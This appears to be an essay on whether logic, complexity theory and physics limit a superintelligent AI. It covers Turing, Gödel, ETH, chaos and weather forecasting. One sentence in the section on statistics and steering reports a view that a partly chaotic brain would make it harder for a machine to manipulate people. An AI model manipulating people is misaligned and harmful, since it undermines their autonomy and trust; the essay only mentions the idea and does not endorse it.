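Some limits apply to every computer program, however intelligent. Logicians proved the oldest of them in the 1930s, before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. A superintelligent system running on ordinary computers would also be a program, so Genewein and colleagues are right that it would not be omnipotent. It is less obvious how much these theorems would restrict it, because each is easy to mistake for a stronger claim.

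### The halting problem

A program that counts up from 1 until it reaches 100 will stop, but one that counts up from 1 until it reaches 0 never will. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

If someone had written a perfect checker, a programmer could build it into a new program, called Contrary, that takes the text of another program as input. Contrary uses the checker to determine whether that other program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary receives its own text, the checker is wrong whichever answer it gives, because Contrary runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no.

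The proof applies to any checker, however clever, so even a superintelligent program could not be a perfect checker. But the proof shows only that every checker fails on some programs. A checker that may answer "I don't know" can still be very useful. In the 2000s, Microsoft researchers built one called Terminator, which proved that many pieces of Windows driver code always finish their work.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with B bits of memory has at most 2ᴮ states, so a program that runs for more than 2ᴮ steps without new input must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, anyone could find out whether a program on a real computer halts by waiting that long, but even with only 300 bits of memory the wait could be 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too long to be practical.

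The halting problem quickly gets harder as Turing machines get larger, as the Busy Beaver numbers show. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n internal states and two symbols can take before stopping when it starts with a blank tape. Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether such a machine stops by running it for that many steps, so no algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870. Machines can evidently still help with individual cases. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, a collection of his blog posts, reports that Jeffrey Ketchersid has since used Claude agents to show that BB(10) is larger than Graham's number, which is far too large to write out with ordinary powers.

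### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about whether programs stop to other aspects of their behaviour. He proved that, for any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it adds two numbers correctly. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then adds its two inputs. The new program adds correctly if P stops and never gives an answer if P runs forever. A perfect test for correct addition could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing showed no algorithm can do. The same construction works for translating Finnish or playing legal chess moves.

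The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, or questions about what it does in its first million steps, which anyone can answer by running it. It also doesn't stop a programmer from writing a program together with a proof that it works. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a proof that about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, meet their specification. A superintelligent system could not judge every program it was given, but it could write only programs it was able to verify.

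### Gödel's theorems

A *formal system* is a list of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that formal systems strong enough for ordinary arithmetic are incomplete. A later, slightly stronger version of his first theorem shows that every consistent system of this kind leaves some statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor refute. His second theorem shows that no such system can prove its own consistency.

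A version of the first theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose a formal system proved only true statements and, for every program, proved either that it stops or that it doesn't. A computer could then decide whether any program stops by generating the system's proofs in order until it found one that settled the question. No computer can do that, so some programs never stop even though the system cannot prove it. Gödel's own proof constructs a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system." If the system proved that sentence, it would have proved something false.

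If ZFC, the axioms of set theory that underlie most of modern mathematics, is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(n) even for some fairly small n. A programmer can write a machine with n states that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and stops if it finds one. If ZFC could prove the value of BB(n), it could also prove that the search never succeeds, which is impossible by the second theorem if ZFC is consistent. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Aaronson proved this for BB(8000), and a rapid series of AI-assisted improvements has since lowered this to BB(230).

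By Gödel's theorems, even a superintelligent system cannot write down a finite list of consistent axioms that settles every question of arithmetic. It could adopt new axioms when the old ones left a question open, as human mathematicians do, but it would have no general method for proving that the new axioms don't introduce contradictions. The theorems give no reason to think that any particular famous conjecture is unprovable.

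### Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that Gödel had shown something much stronger, that the human mind is not a machine. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), he considers someone who claims that a certain machine is a complete model of his mind. The machine's mathematical output corresponds to the theorems of some formal system. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove. Lucas argues that he can see the sentence is true because he understands Gödel's argument, so he can do something the machine can't. Since he could repeat this for any machine, he concludes that he is not one. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), concluding that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

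Hilary Putnam had already answered this argument in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent, and he would have no way to know this about a formal system that described a whole human mind.

Lucas replied that an inconsistent machine would be a poor model of a mind, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. But people hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything, and good logicians have mistaken inconsistent systems for consistent ones. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, was about to publish the second volume of his system in 1902 when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

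Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but that doesn't make their minds more powerful than his. A Gödel sentence may similarly reflect a limit of one particular system, and a person described by a formal system would have a limit of the same kind.

Penrose offered a second version of the argument in 1994 that relies on people knowing that their own mathematical reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not people are machines. If he is right, the contradiction Penrose derives gives no reason to reject the idea that people are machines.

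Even if the argument from Gödel's theorem succeeded, it would show only that people have one ability that digital computers lack, and Penrose leaves open that engineers might build a device using the same physics as the brain. The argument also applies only to machines that never contradict themselves, which current AI systems are not. The hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 included a claim about the Hodge conjecture that turned out to contain a sign error. According to Aaronson, the same model still solved roughly 10 percent of about 4,000 open problems, with about three hours of computing for each. The figure is provisional because no human had yet read and understood most of the proofs, but machines can evidently do a good deal of research mathematics without special insight into Gödel sentences.

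### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. It concerns search algorithms, which look for the best option by trying one after another. All such algorithms that never repeat an option have the same average performance across all possible ways of assigning values to the options. Wolpert had proved similar results for learning from examples the year before.

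Suppose, for example, that each day is either sunny or rainy, and a forecaster sees three days before predicting the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day sequences. Each three-day history can be followed by either sun or rain, so any prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other. Every forecasting method, including predicting whatever seems least likely, is therefore right in 8 of the 16 sequences.

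The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that succeeds without any assumptions. It does not show, as some critics claim, that no system can be generally intelligent. The theorem applies equally to people, and by the critics' reasoning, Isaac Newton would predict no better than a coin toss. That reasoning overlooks the patterns in the real world. The theorem gives every sequence equal weight, and most long sequences have no pattern, but real weather does, because fronts take days to pass. A superintelligent system would need a bias toward the kinds of pattern that occur in its world, and someone could always describe an artificial world in which that bias made it perform worse than a far less intelligent system.

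### NP-hardness and the travelling salesman

The theorems of Turing, Rice and Gödel concern what machines can do with unlimited time. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that how long a computation takes is more than a practical matter, even once we know a machine can do it. He is surely right for most questions about superintelligence, since a correct answer is useless if computing it takes longer than the universe will last.

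If P and NP are different, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that they are different. According to a June post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers don't even have a viable approach to the question. Aaronson observes that OpenAI's October results did not include a proof, "surely not for lack of trying." Most experts believe this limit holds, but without a proof it is less secure than Turing's.

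NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and large instances of an NP-hard problem can sometimes be solved exactly. The travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is NP-hard. For 85,900 points, the number of possible trips has more than 386,000 digits. One of the best general guarantees on the running time of an exact method, from 1962, grows in proportion to n²2ⁿ for n points, which is more than 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps for a problem of this size. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found a trip through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. The work took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

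They avoided checking all the trips by calculating a lower bound on the length of any trip. In a small example, two islands have three towns each. Towns on the same island are 1 kilometre apart, and towns on different islands are 10 kilometres apart. Every round trip uses two roads at each town. The shortest set of roads with that property is a triangle on each island, 6 kilometres in all. The two triangles don't form a round trip, but no round trip can be shorter than 6 kilometres. A round trip must also cross between the islands at least twice. With that rule added, the shortest set has two crossings and four short roads, for a total of 24 kilometres. A round trip of that length exists, so it must be the shortest. For large problems, the solver adds thousands of such rules and splits the remaining cases until the bound equals the length of the best known trip.

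When researchers cannot prove that an answer is optimal, the same method can show how close it is to the optimum. Researchers have found a route through about 1.9 million towns and cities around the world that is at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible route.

These successes depend on the instances. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed a layout of 200 points that took Concorde, the leading exact solver, several days to solve, over a million times longer than an ordinary instance of similar size. A superintelligent system might find a better method for those layouts, but if P and NP differ, every method that is always correct will be slow on some instances.

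Whether a problem's worst-case hardness matters in practice depends on who chooses the instances. Nobody places towns to make a delivery company's routes hard to plan, but a designer of encryption deliberately chooses hard problems. Encryption needs problems that are hard in nearly every instance. NP-hardness does not guarantee this, because a problem can be NP-hard even if most of its instances are easy. In *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, Aaronson (2019) describes meeting practical people who find it obvious that P and NP differ in real life, and just as many who find the opposite obvious because solvers work so well.

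### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness leaves open a wide range of running times above polynomial, so theorists rely on stronger assumptions to narrow down how slow the best algorithms must be. The most widely used is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns a problem called 3-SAT. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes it as a puzzle with n on/off switches and a set of rules, each involving at most three switches. For example, one rule might require at least one of switches 4 and 7 to be on. The question is whether any setting of the switches obeys all the rules. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. Known algorithms did better, and one took roughly 1.31ⁿ steps. According to ETH, no algorithm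 can reduce the base of this exponential below some fixed number greater than 1.

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved this. The primary documents are OpenAI's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, dated October 25, and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, dated October 26, which names Claude as its author. Both companies claim an algorithm that runs in time

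2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, though extremely slowly. For large enough n, the exponent therefore falls below any fixed fraction of n, which ETH rules out.

OpenAI's document contains two methods, and Dias and Lima explain the slower one with three switches. The rules are "switch 1 or switch 2" and "switch 2 or switch 3," and the aim is to count the settings that obey both, which is 5 of the 8. If the rules had no switch in common, one could count the settings for each separately and multiply, which is much quicker in large puzzles. So the method gradually replaces switch 2 in the second rule with switch 3, using the blend (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The count then becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule no longer involves switch 2, so the puzzle splits and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From that value and the line's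 slope of −2, one can work back to the original count of 5 at T = 0. The difficulty in a large puzzle is making it split at enough values of T without the slopes requiring too much computation.

#### How far experts have checked it

Both companies say they checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal argument (GeekWeek, *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*). OpenAI's formal version covers a slightly weaker running time than its paper does (Root.cz, *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*), but that running time is still fast enough to refute ETH. A Lean check makes a gap in the reasoning very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims.

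Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organizing an independent review. They wrote that their participation should not count as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Williams, who has long doubted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, told AFP that he felt vindicated, in an interview The Standard published as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

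Other specialists have written about the refutations before the review is finished, but they describe their status differently. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as false. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) discuss the consequences on the stated assumption that the proofs are correct, while *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) still calls the algorithms "reported." The hypothesis is very probably false, but until the reviewers finish, the Genewein report's "candidate refutations" is still the accurate phrase.

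#### What a refutation would change

Hundreds of papers use ETH to show that particular problems have no fast algorithm. These results are conditional lower bounds of the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes at least so long," and without ETH they establish nothing about the problem. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told *WIRED* that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

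Brunner and colleagues think most of the damage is easy to repair. They propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which is weaker than ETH. It allows the exponent to shrink from n to n divided by a slowly growing quantity, as in the new algorithms, but not to a smaller power such as n⁰·⁹⁹. They show that the usual proofs still work under this assumption, with slightly weaker conclusions. For the travelling-salesman problem with points on a flat map, ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, or n⁰·⁵. The older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n⁰·⁴⁹.

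Some problems would get faster algorithms in theory, including finding the largest set of party guests who are all strangers to one another. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several other problems that seem to be excluded because their solutions must form a connected network, a condition that takes too many switches to express.

None of this would show that P equals NP, because the new running time still grows faster than every polynomial. For a million switches, it comes to about 2⁷⁰⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps if the unstated constant in the exponent is 1. A polynomial as steep as n¹⁰ would give 10⁶⁰ steps, or about 2¹⁹⁹.

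Computers would not solve puzzles any faster, either. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant is 3, OpenAI's general bound beats trying every setting only above about 10¹²⁶ switches, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, they traced the constants through the proof of the faster method and found no guaranteed gain for any puzzle that anyone could write down. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that the family of algorithms it studies gains nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. Similarly, in 2015 László Babai found a much faster worst-case method for deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. According to *waves hazards and guesses* (2016), Babai himself said that it could not compete with existing software, which almost always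 solves the problem very well.

The episode is still a warning against treating a widely believed hypothesis as an established fact. In the same month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams used an idea from an Anthropic model to find slightly faster algorithms for two standard problems. Theorists had believed for half a century that the previous running times were optimal. AI results have also strengthened limits. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the best known approximation is NP-hard. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) uses the same kind of fast counting as the new algorithms to derive limits on what certain circuits can compute.

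### Can a machine learn to be like a person?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues present an impossibility proof that uses NP-hardness to argue against human-level AI. They imagine an engineer who tries to produce human-like behaviour by machine learning. She may use any learning method, her data are free of errors, and her program only has to match human behaviour noticeably better than chance. They argue that even under these favourable conditions, no feasible method can reliably succeed.

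Their proof is a reduction from a problem about learning programs.

1. The hard problem provides examples of situations and responses, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short program gives all the right responses, or no short program does noticeably better than chance.
2. Suppose the engineer has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. Give it these examples as though they were records of human behaviour.
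3. Test the program it produces on new examples. If it does better than chance, the first possibility is true, and otherwise the second is.
4. The method therefore solves the hard problem quickly. But that problem is NP-hard in a sense that allows random choices, so a fast solution would give fast randomized algorithms for everything in NP, which experts consider very unlikely.

The proof needs no more than that assumption, so the collapse of ETH would leave it untouched.

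In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy objects to the second step. The examples from the hard problem can follow any distribution, including one constructed to hide the pattern, whereas human behaviour follows particular distributions. A method that learns from human data only has to work on human data, and it may fail completely on the examples in step 2 without performing any worse on that data. He adds that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the biases of actual learning systems, which favour some patterns over others.

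This objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands. The proof's reasoning would also imply that no feasible method could learn to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, since one could replace the pictures with examples from the hard problem. Narrow vision systems learned to tell them apart years ago. The error resembles the misuse of the no-free-lunch theorems, where people treat an average over all possible worlds as if it described the actual one. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly reply that nobody has described which distributions human behaviour follows, so nobody has proved that learning it is feasible either. The question their paper claimed to settle therefore remains open.

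Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion without a reduction. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that no one can model such systems mathematically in a form that runs on a computer. They define a complex system as one that keeps changing how it works and depends on its history and surroundings. They argue that no fixed set of equations describes such a system, and that machine learning can't model it either because data about its past are not a representative sample of its future.

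The argument is correct that nobody can calculate what a particular brain will do next. The same is true of what a particular storm will do in a month, yet meteorologists can simulate storms that behave like real ones. An artificial mind would not have to duplicate any particular person. It might not resemble a brain at all, just as Deep Blue won at chess without a model of its opponent's nervous system. The argument depends mostly on the unproved premise that intelligence requires a model of the system that produces it.

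Landgrebe and Smith had also made a testable claim in a 2019 paper, *There Is No Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that AGI requires the ability to conduct convincing dialogue, and that for mathematical reasons no machine could master human dialogue in full generality. Since then, judges have picked GPT-5 over a real person in 59 percent of 15-minute conversations. Most of those judges made small talk, so Landgrebe and Smith can still argue that no machine has mastered dialogue in full generality. But they also argued that machine learning could not be extended from translation to dialogue, and on any ordinary reading it has been.

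### Is advanced AI unpredictable or unexplainable?

In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2023), Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy collect results of this kind and sort them into five groups by how they work. Deduction covers theorems such as Turing's and Gödel's, and induction covers limits on learning from examples. Intractability covers problems that take too long to solve. Indistinguishability covers cases where the available information cannot separate two possibilities, and trade-offs cover cases where a system cannot meet two desirable conditions at once. They found that some of the theorems are too specific to apply widely or depend on hidden assumptions. Their main conclusion is that the deductive results rule out guaranteeing security with 100 percent certainty.

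Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can certify every possible program. Particular programs can still be certified, as the seL4 microkernel has been.

In separate papers, Yampolskiy goes further and argues that advanced AI is both unpredictable and unexplainable. He argues that it is unpredictable because a person who could always predict a superintelligent system's decisions would be as intelligent as the system. This is plausible for an unaided person predicting every decision, but it doesn't rule out weaker predictions, such as that a chess engine will beat its programmer, and these may be all anyone needs. General theorems add little here. A language model that can write at most 10,000 words per reply always stops, so the halting problem doesn't arise for a single reply. Anyone with a copy of the model and its settings can find out what it will write by running it. Some programs' results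 can't be obtained much faster than by running them, but the theorem that proves this doesn't establish whether a given AI system is one of those programs.

Yampolskiy uses "unexplainability" to mean that for some decisions no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. If a completely accurate explanation must account for every one of a trillion parameters, this is true of today's models, and no theorem is needed to show it. Recent mathematics offers some evidence on the separate question of whether people can have an explanation that is good enough. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for roughly 17 years when OpenAI published its proof. She found the proof nearly impossible to read without AI help and called one part "alien craziness." Aaronson recounts that about three weeks later, after studying it with colleagues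 and GPT-6 Astra, she was explaining its main ideas to other researchers at a whiteboard.

A harder case followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. The organization that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The argument is accurate and complete, but no person could read it all. Its length doesn't show that every proof of the theorem must be that long. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports.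 If his draft is correct, people will have a proof they can read.

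## Physical limits and the limits of prediction

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limits on a superintelligent system. Two come from logic and complexity theory, and the other four concern the physical world.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | How fast signals travel, and how fast, how compactly and on how little energy a machine can compute |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather, which run at their own pace unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them |
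| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone can make with finite space and energy, and how quickly |
| Ignorance | Prediction and control, because knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision |
| Complexity | Problems that take too long to solve, at least in the worst case |
| Logic | Questions that no program can settle |

Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a particular feat is possible, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. A law of physics would rule out a cure for ageing only if every possible cure broke that law, and nobody has shown that every cure would. Even if a cure is consistent with physics, people may not be able to find it.

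### How far away the physical bounds are

A computer erases a bit when it resets a memory cell to zero regardless of what the cell held before. This reduces two possible states to one, so by the second law of thermodynamics the computer must release heat. Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) gives it as kT ln 2 of energy per erased bit, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that never discarded information could in principle use less.

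The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. How much computing the brain does with that power is uncertain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways of estimating it in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). Estimates based on what neurons and synapses do ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance.

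Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, 35 times the brain's power. If each operation has to erase 1,000 bits, which is only a guess, a machine running at Landauer's limit on the brain's 20 watts could reach nearly 7,000 times Carlsmith's figure for operations a second.

The limits on speed are much further away. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy determines how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another. In the 1960s Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined this with Einstein's E = mc² and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used a slightly different bound to describe the "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations a second and store about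 10³¹ bits.

Lloyd's figure is about 5 × 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. An elementary operation does much less than a multiplication, but even if a multiplication took a million of them, the ratio would still be about 5 × 10²⁹. Nobody knows how to build Lloyd's computer, which would have to turn its entire mass into energy, as much as 21 million tons of TNT release, and contain it within one litre.

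Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's computer stores far less than this, because only a black hole would reach the bound.

The speed of light also allows signals to travel much faster than they do in the brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. The limit matters more for a very large machine whose parts have to work together. A message takes at least 43 milliseconds to travel the width of the Earth, and a processor running at three billion steps a second would complete nearly 130 million steps in that time.

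These bounds therefore give no reason to expect a ceiling near human ability. They do restrict brute force, even for a mind at the limits of computation, which Yampolskiy suggests may be the largest mind that could physically exist. If Lloyd's computer had tested one combination of on/off switches per operation since the Big Bang, it would by now have tested every combination of 227 switches. Two such computers running for the same time would have covered 228.

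### Why better measurements buy so little

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every 1.5 days, halving the initial measurement error keeps the forecast useful for 1.5 days longer. Reducing the initial error by a factor of a million adds about 30 days, since a million is about 2²⁰.

| Improvement in the starting measurements | Doublings | Extra days of useful forecast |
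|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 5 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 15 |
| 1 million times | 20 | 30 |
| 1 trillion times | 40 | 60 |

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos sets a low limit on some kinds of prediction, however intelligent the predictor. They wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. They dispute the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that a vast enough intellect could calculate the entire future if it knew the position of everything in the universe and the forces acting on it. They reply that nobody will ever have exact positions, because instruments have finite precision and quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. In a chaotic system, that uncertainty eventually grows large enough to see.

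In pinball, a tiny uncertainty in the ball's position grows large within seconds. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that the uncertainty grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks, because paths that arrive slightly apart strike the curved edge at different angles. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom has become about 2.4 centimetres, as large as the disks themselves. To predict another 12 bounces, a player would have to know the starting position to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, which is thousands of times smaller than a proton and far smaller than the distance the atoms in the ball move as they vibrate.

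In this kind of chaos, better data always helps a little. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that some systems have a fixed prediction horizon that no improvement in the data can extend. His argument depends on small features of the atmosphere changing faster than large ones. A gust lasts seconds, a thunderstorm an hour or so, and a large storm system several days. An error in a small feature therefore grows quickly, then spreads to features of the next size up.

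Suppose that halving the size of the smallest feature that instruments can detect adds four days to the forecast the first time, two the second, one the third, and so on. The total gain approaches eight days but never exceeds it, even with perfect instruments. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which every halving of the error adds the same number of days.

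### Testing the two-week limit

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the rule that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit Lorenz. Charney's group extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates are somewhat longer. In simulations that compare two nearly identical atmospheres, the difference stops growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts gives some skill up to about 23 days.

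Vonich and Hakim looked for starting conditions that would give good forecasts for longer than that. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting model trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. They worked backwards from the known outcome.

1. Run GraphCast from ERA5's record of the weather at the starting time.
2. Compare the forecast with what ERA5 shows for the following days.
3. Calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect the error, and adjust all the values slightly to reduce it.
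4. Repeat many times, starting with a two-day forecast and lengthening it by three days at a time.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error on day ten fell by 86 percent on average and by 77 percent in the worst case. They extended the search to 32 days for 61 of the starting times. Those forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed above the usual threshold for usefulness for 27.5 days, and they showed some detectable skill until day 33.

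The result shows that good starting conditions exist for this model, but Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that it does not show a forecaster could have found them in time. Someone who had filmed a game of pinball could similarly search for a starting position that made a simulator reproduce the game. Chaos helps such a search, because tiny changes at the start can steer the simulator almost anywhere later. However, the search could not have fitted just any sequence of weather, because the starting values amount to only about 1.6 percent of the numbers it had to match.

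Two details suggest that forecasters could not easily use the method. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error on day four fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the improved data, but the gap suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The search also needed very fine adjustments. For periods longer than 14 days, the researchers had to switch from 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, to 64-bit numbers, and no network of instruments measures the whole atmosphere even to seven digits.

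Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation is that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns really are predictable for this long, and that small-scale errors affect them only weakly. Errors in GraphCast double about once a day, as in ordinary chaos, but lack the rapid early growth that Lorenz's argument requires.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why AI weather models lack the butterfly effect. The models learn from data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so they never learn how errors in those motions spread. The researchers tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different amounts of detail. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast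 them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data showed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather, which has versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time, follows the same pattern. Small errors grew slowly in the 24-hour version, whose forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, but much faster in the 1-hour version, whose forecasts stayed useful for only 2 days. Part of this difference may have a simpler cause, since the 1-hour version takes 24 steps to cover a day and each step can add its own error.

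If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, a model like GraphCast can't settle whether the real atmosphere has a fixed horizon, because the model would have no horizon even if the atmosphere did. Vonich and Hakim did compare their forecasts with real weather, but they used at least the first 14 days of that weather to find the starting conditions. In a fairer test, the search used only those 14 days, and the forecasts still beat ordinary ones until the two became about equally accurate near day 30. After day 14, though, their errors grew about as fast as an ordinary forecast's do early on, so much of the later advantage may come from that 14-day head start. A convincing test would find the better starting conditions first and then forecast a month that hasn't happened yet. Until someone does that, two weeks is a reasonable estimate of what forecasters can achieve with a single forecast, but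 there is little reason to consider it a law of nature.

Confident claims of impossibility have been wrong in weather forecasting before. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but current models learned from about 40 years. The estimate was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today and sees what followed. A neural network instead learns general rules for how weather changes, and can apply what it learns from one region to another.

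### Statistics and steering

Some useful predictions are possible even in chaotic systems. Nobody can predict the winning numbers of a fair roulette wheel, but a casino can predict its yearly profit. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligent system might find patterns that people have missed. In more complicated systems, the statistics themselves can change unpredictably.

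They suspect that the brain is partly chaotic, which would make some human behaviour unpredictable and make it harder for a machine to manipulate people. Chaos could also make a brain much harder to simulate. If single neurons amplify tiny disturbances, a model that treats each neuron as a simple unit may fail, and engineers might have to simulate proteins or even atoms. The weather results are some evidence against this, since networks that ignored the fast variables forecast the slow ones better, but a brain may depend on its small parts in ways that a storm does not.

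A more basic objection is that an intelligent agent rarely has to predict a system it can influence. In response to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong argued that more control over outcomes reduces the need for accurate long-range forecasts. Heninger's own numbers support this. If the uncertainty grows fivefold per bounce, a device that could nudge the ball after every bounce would need to measure its position to within 0.2 millimetres to keep it within 1 millimetre of a planned path. It could do this for a thousand bounces while predicting only one bounce ahead each time.

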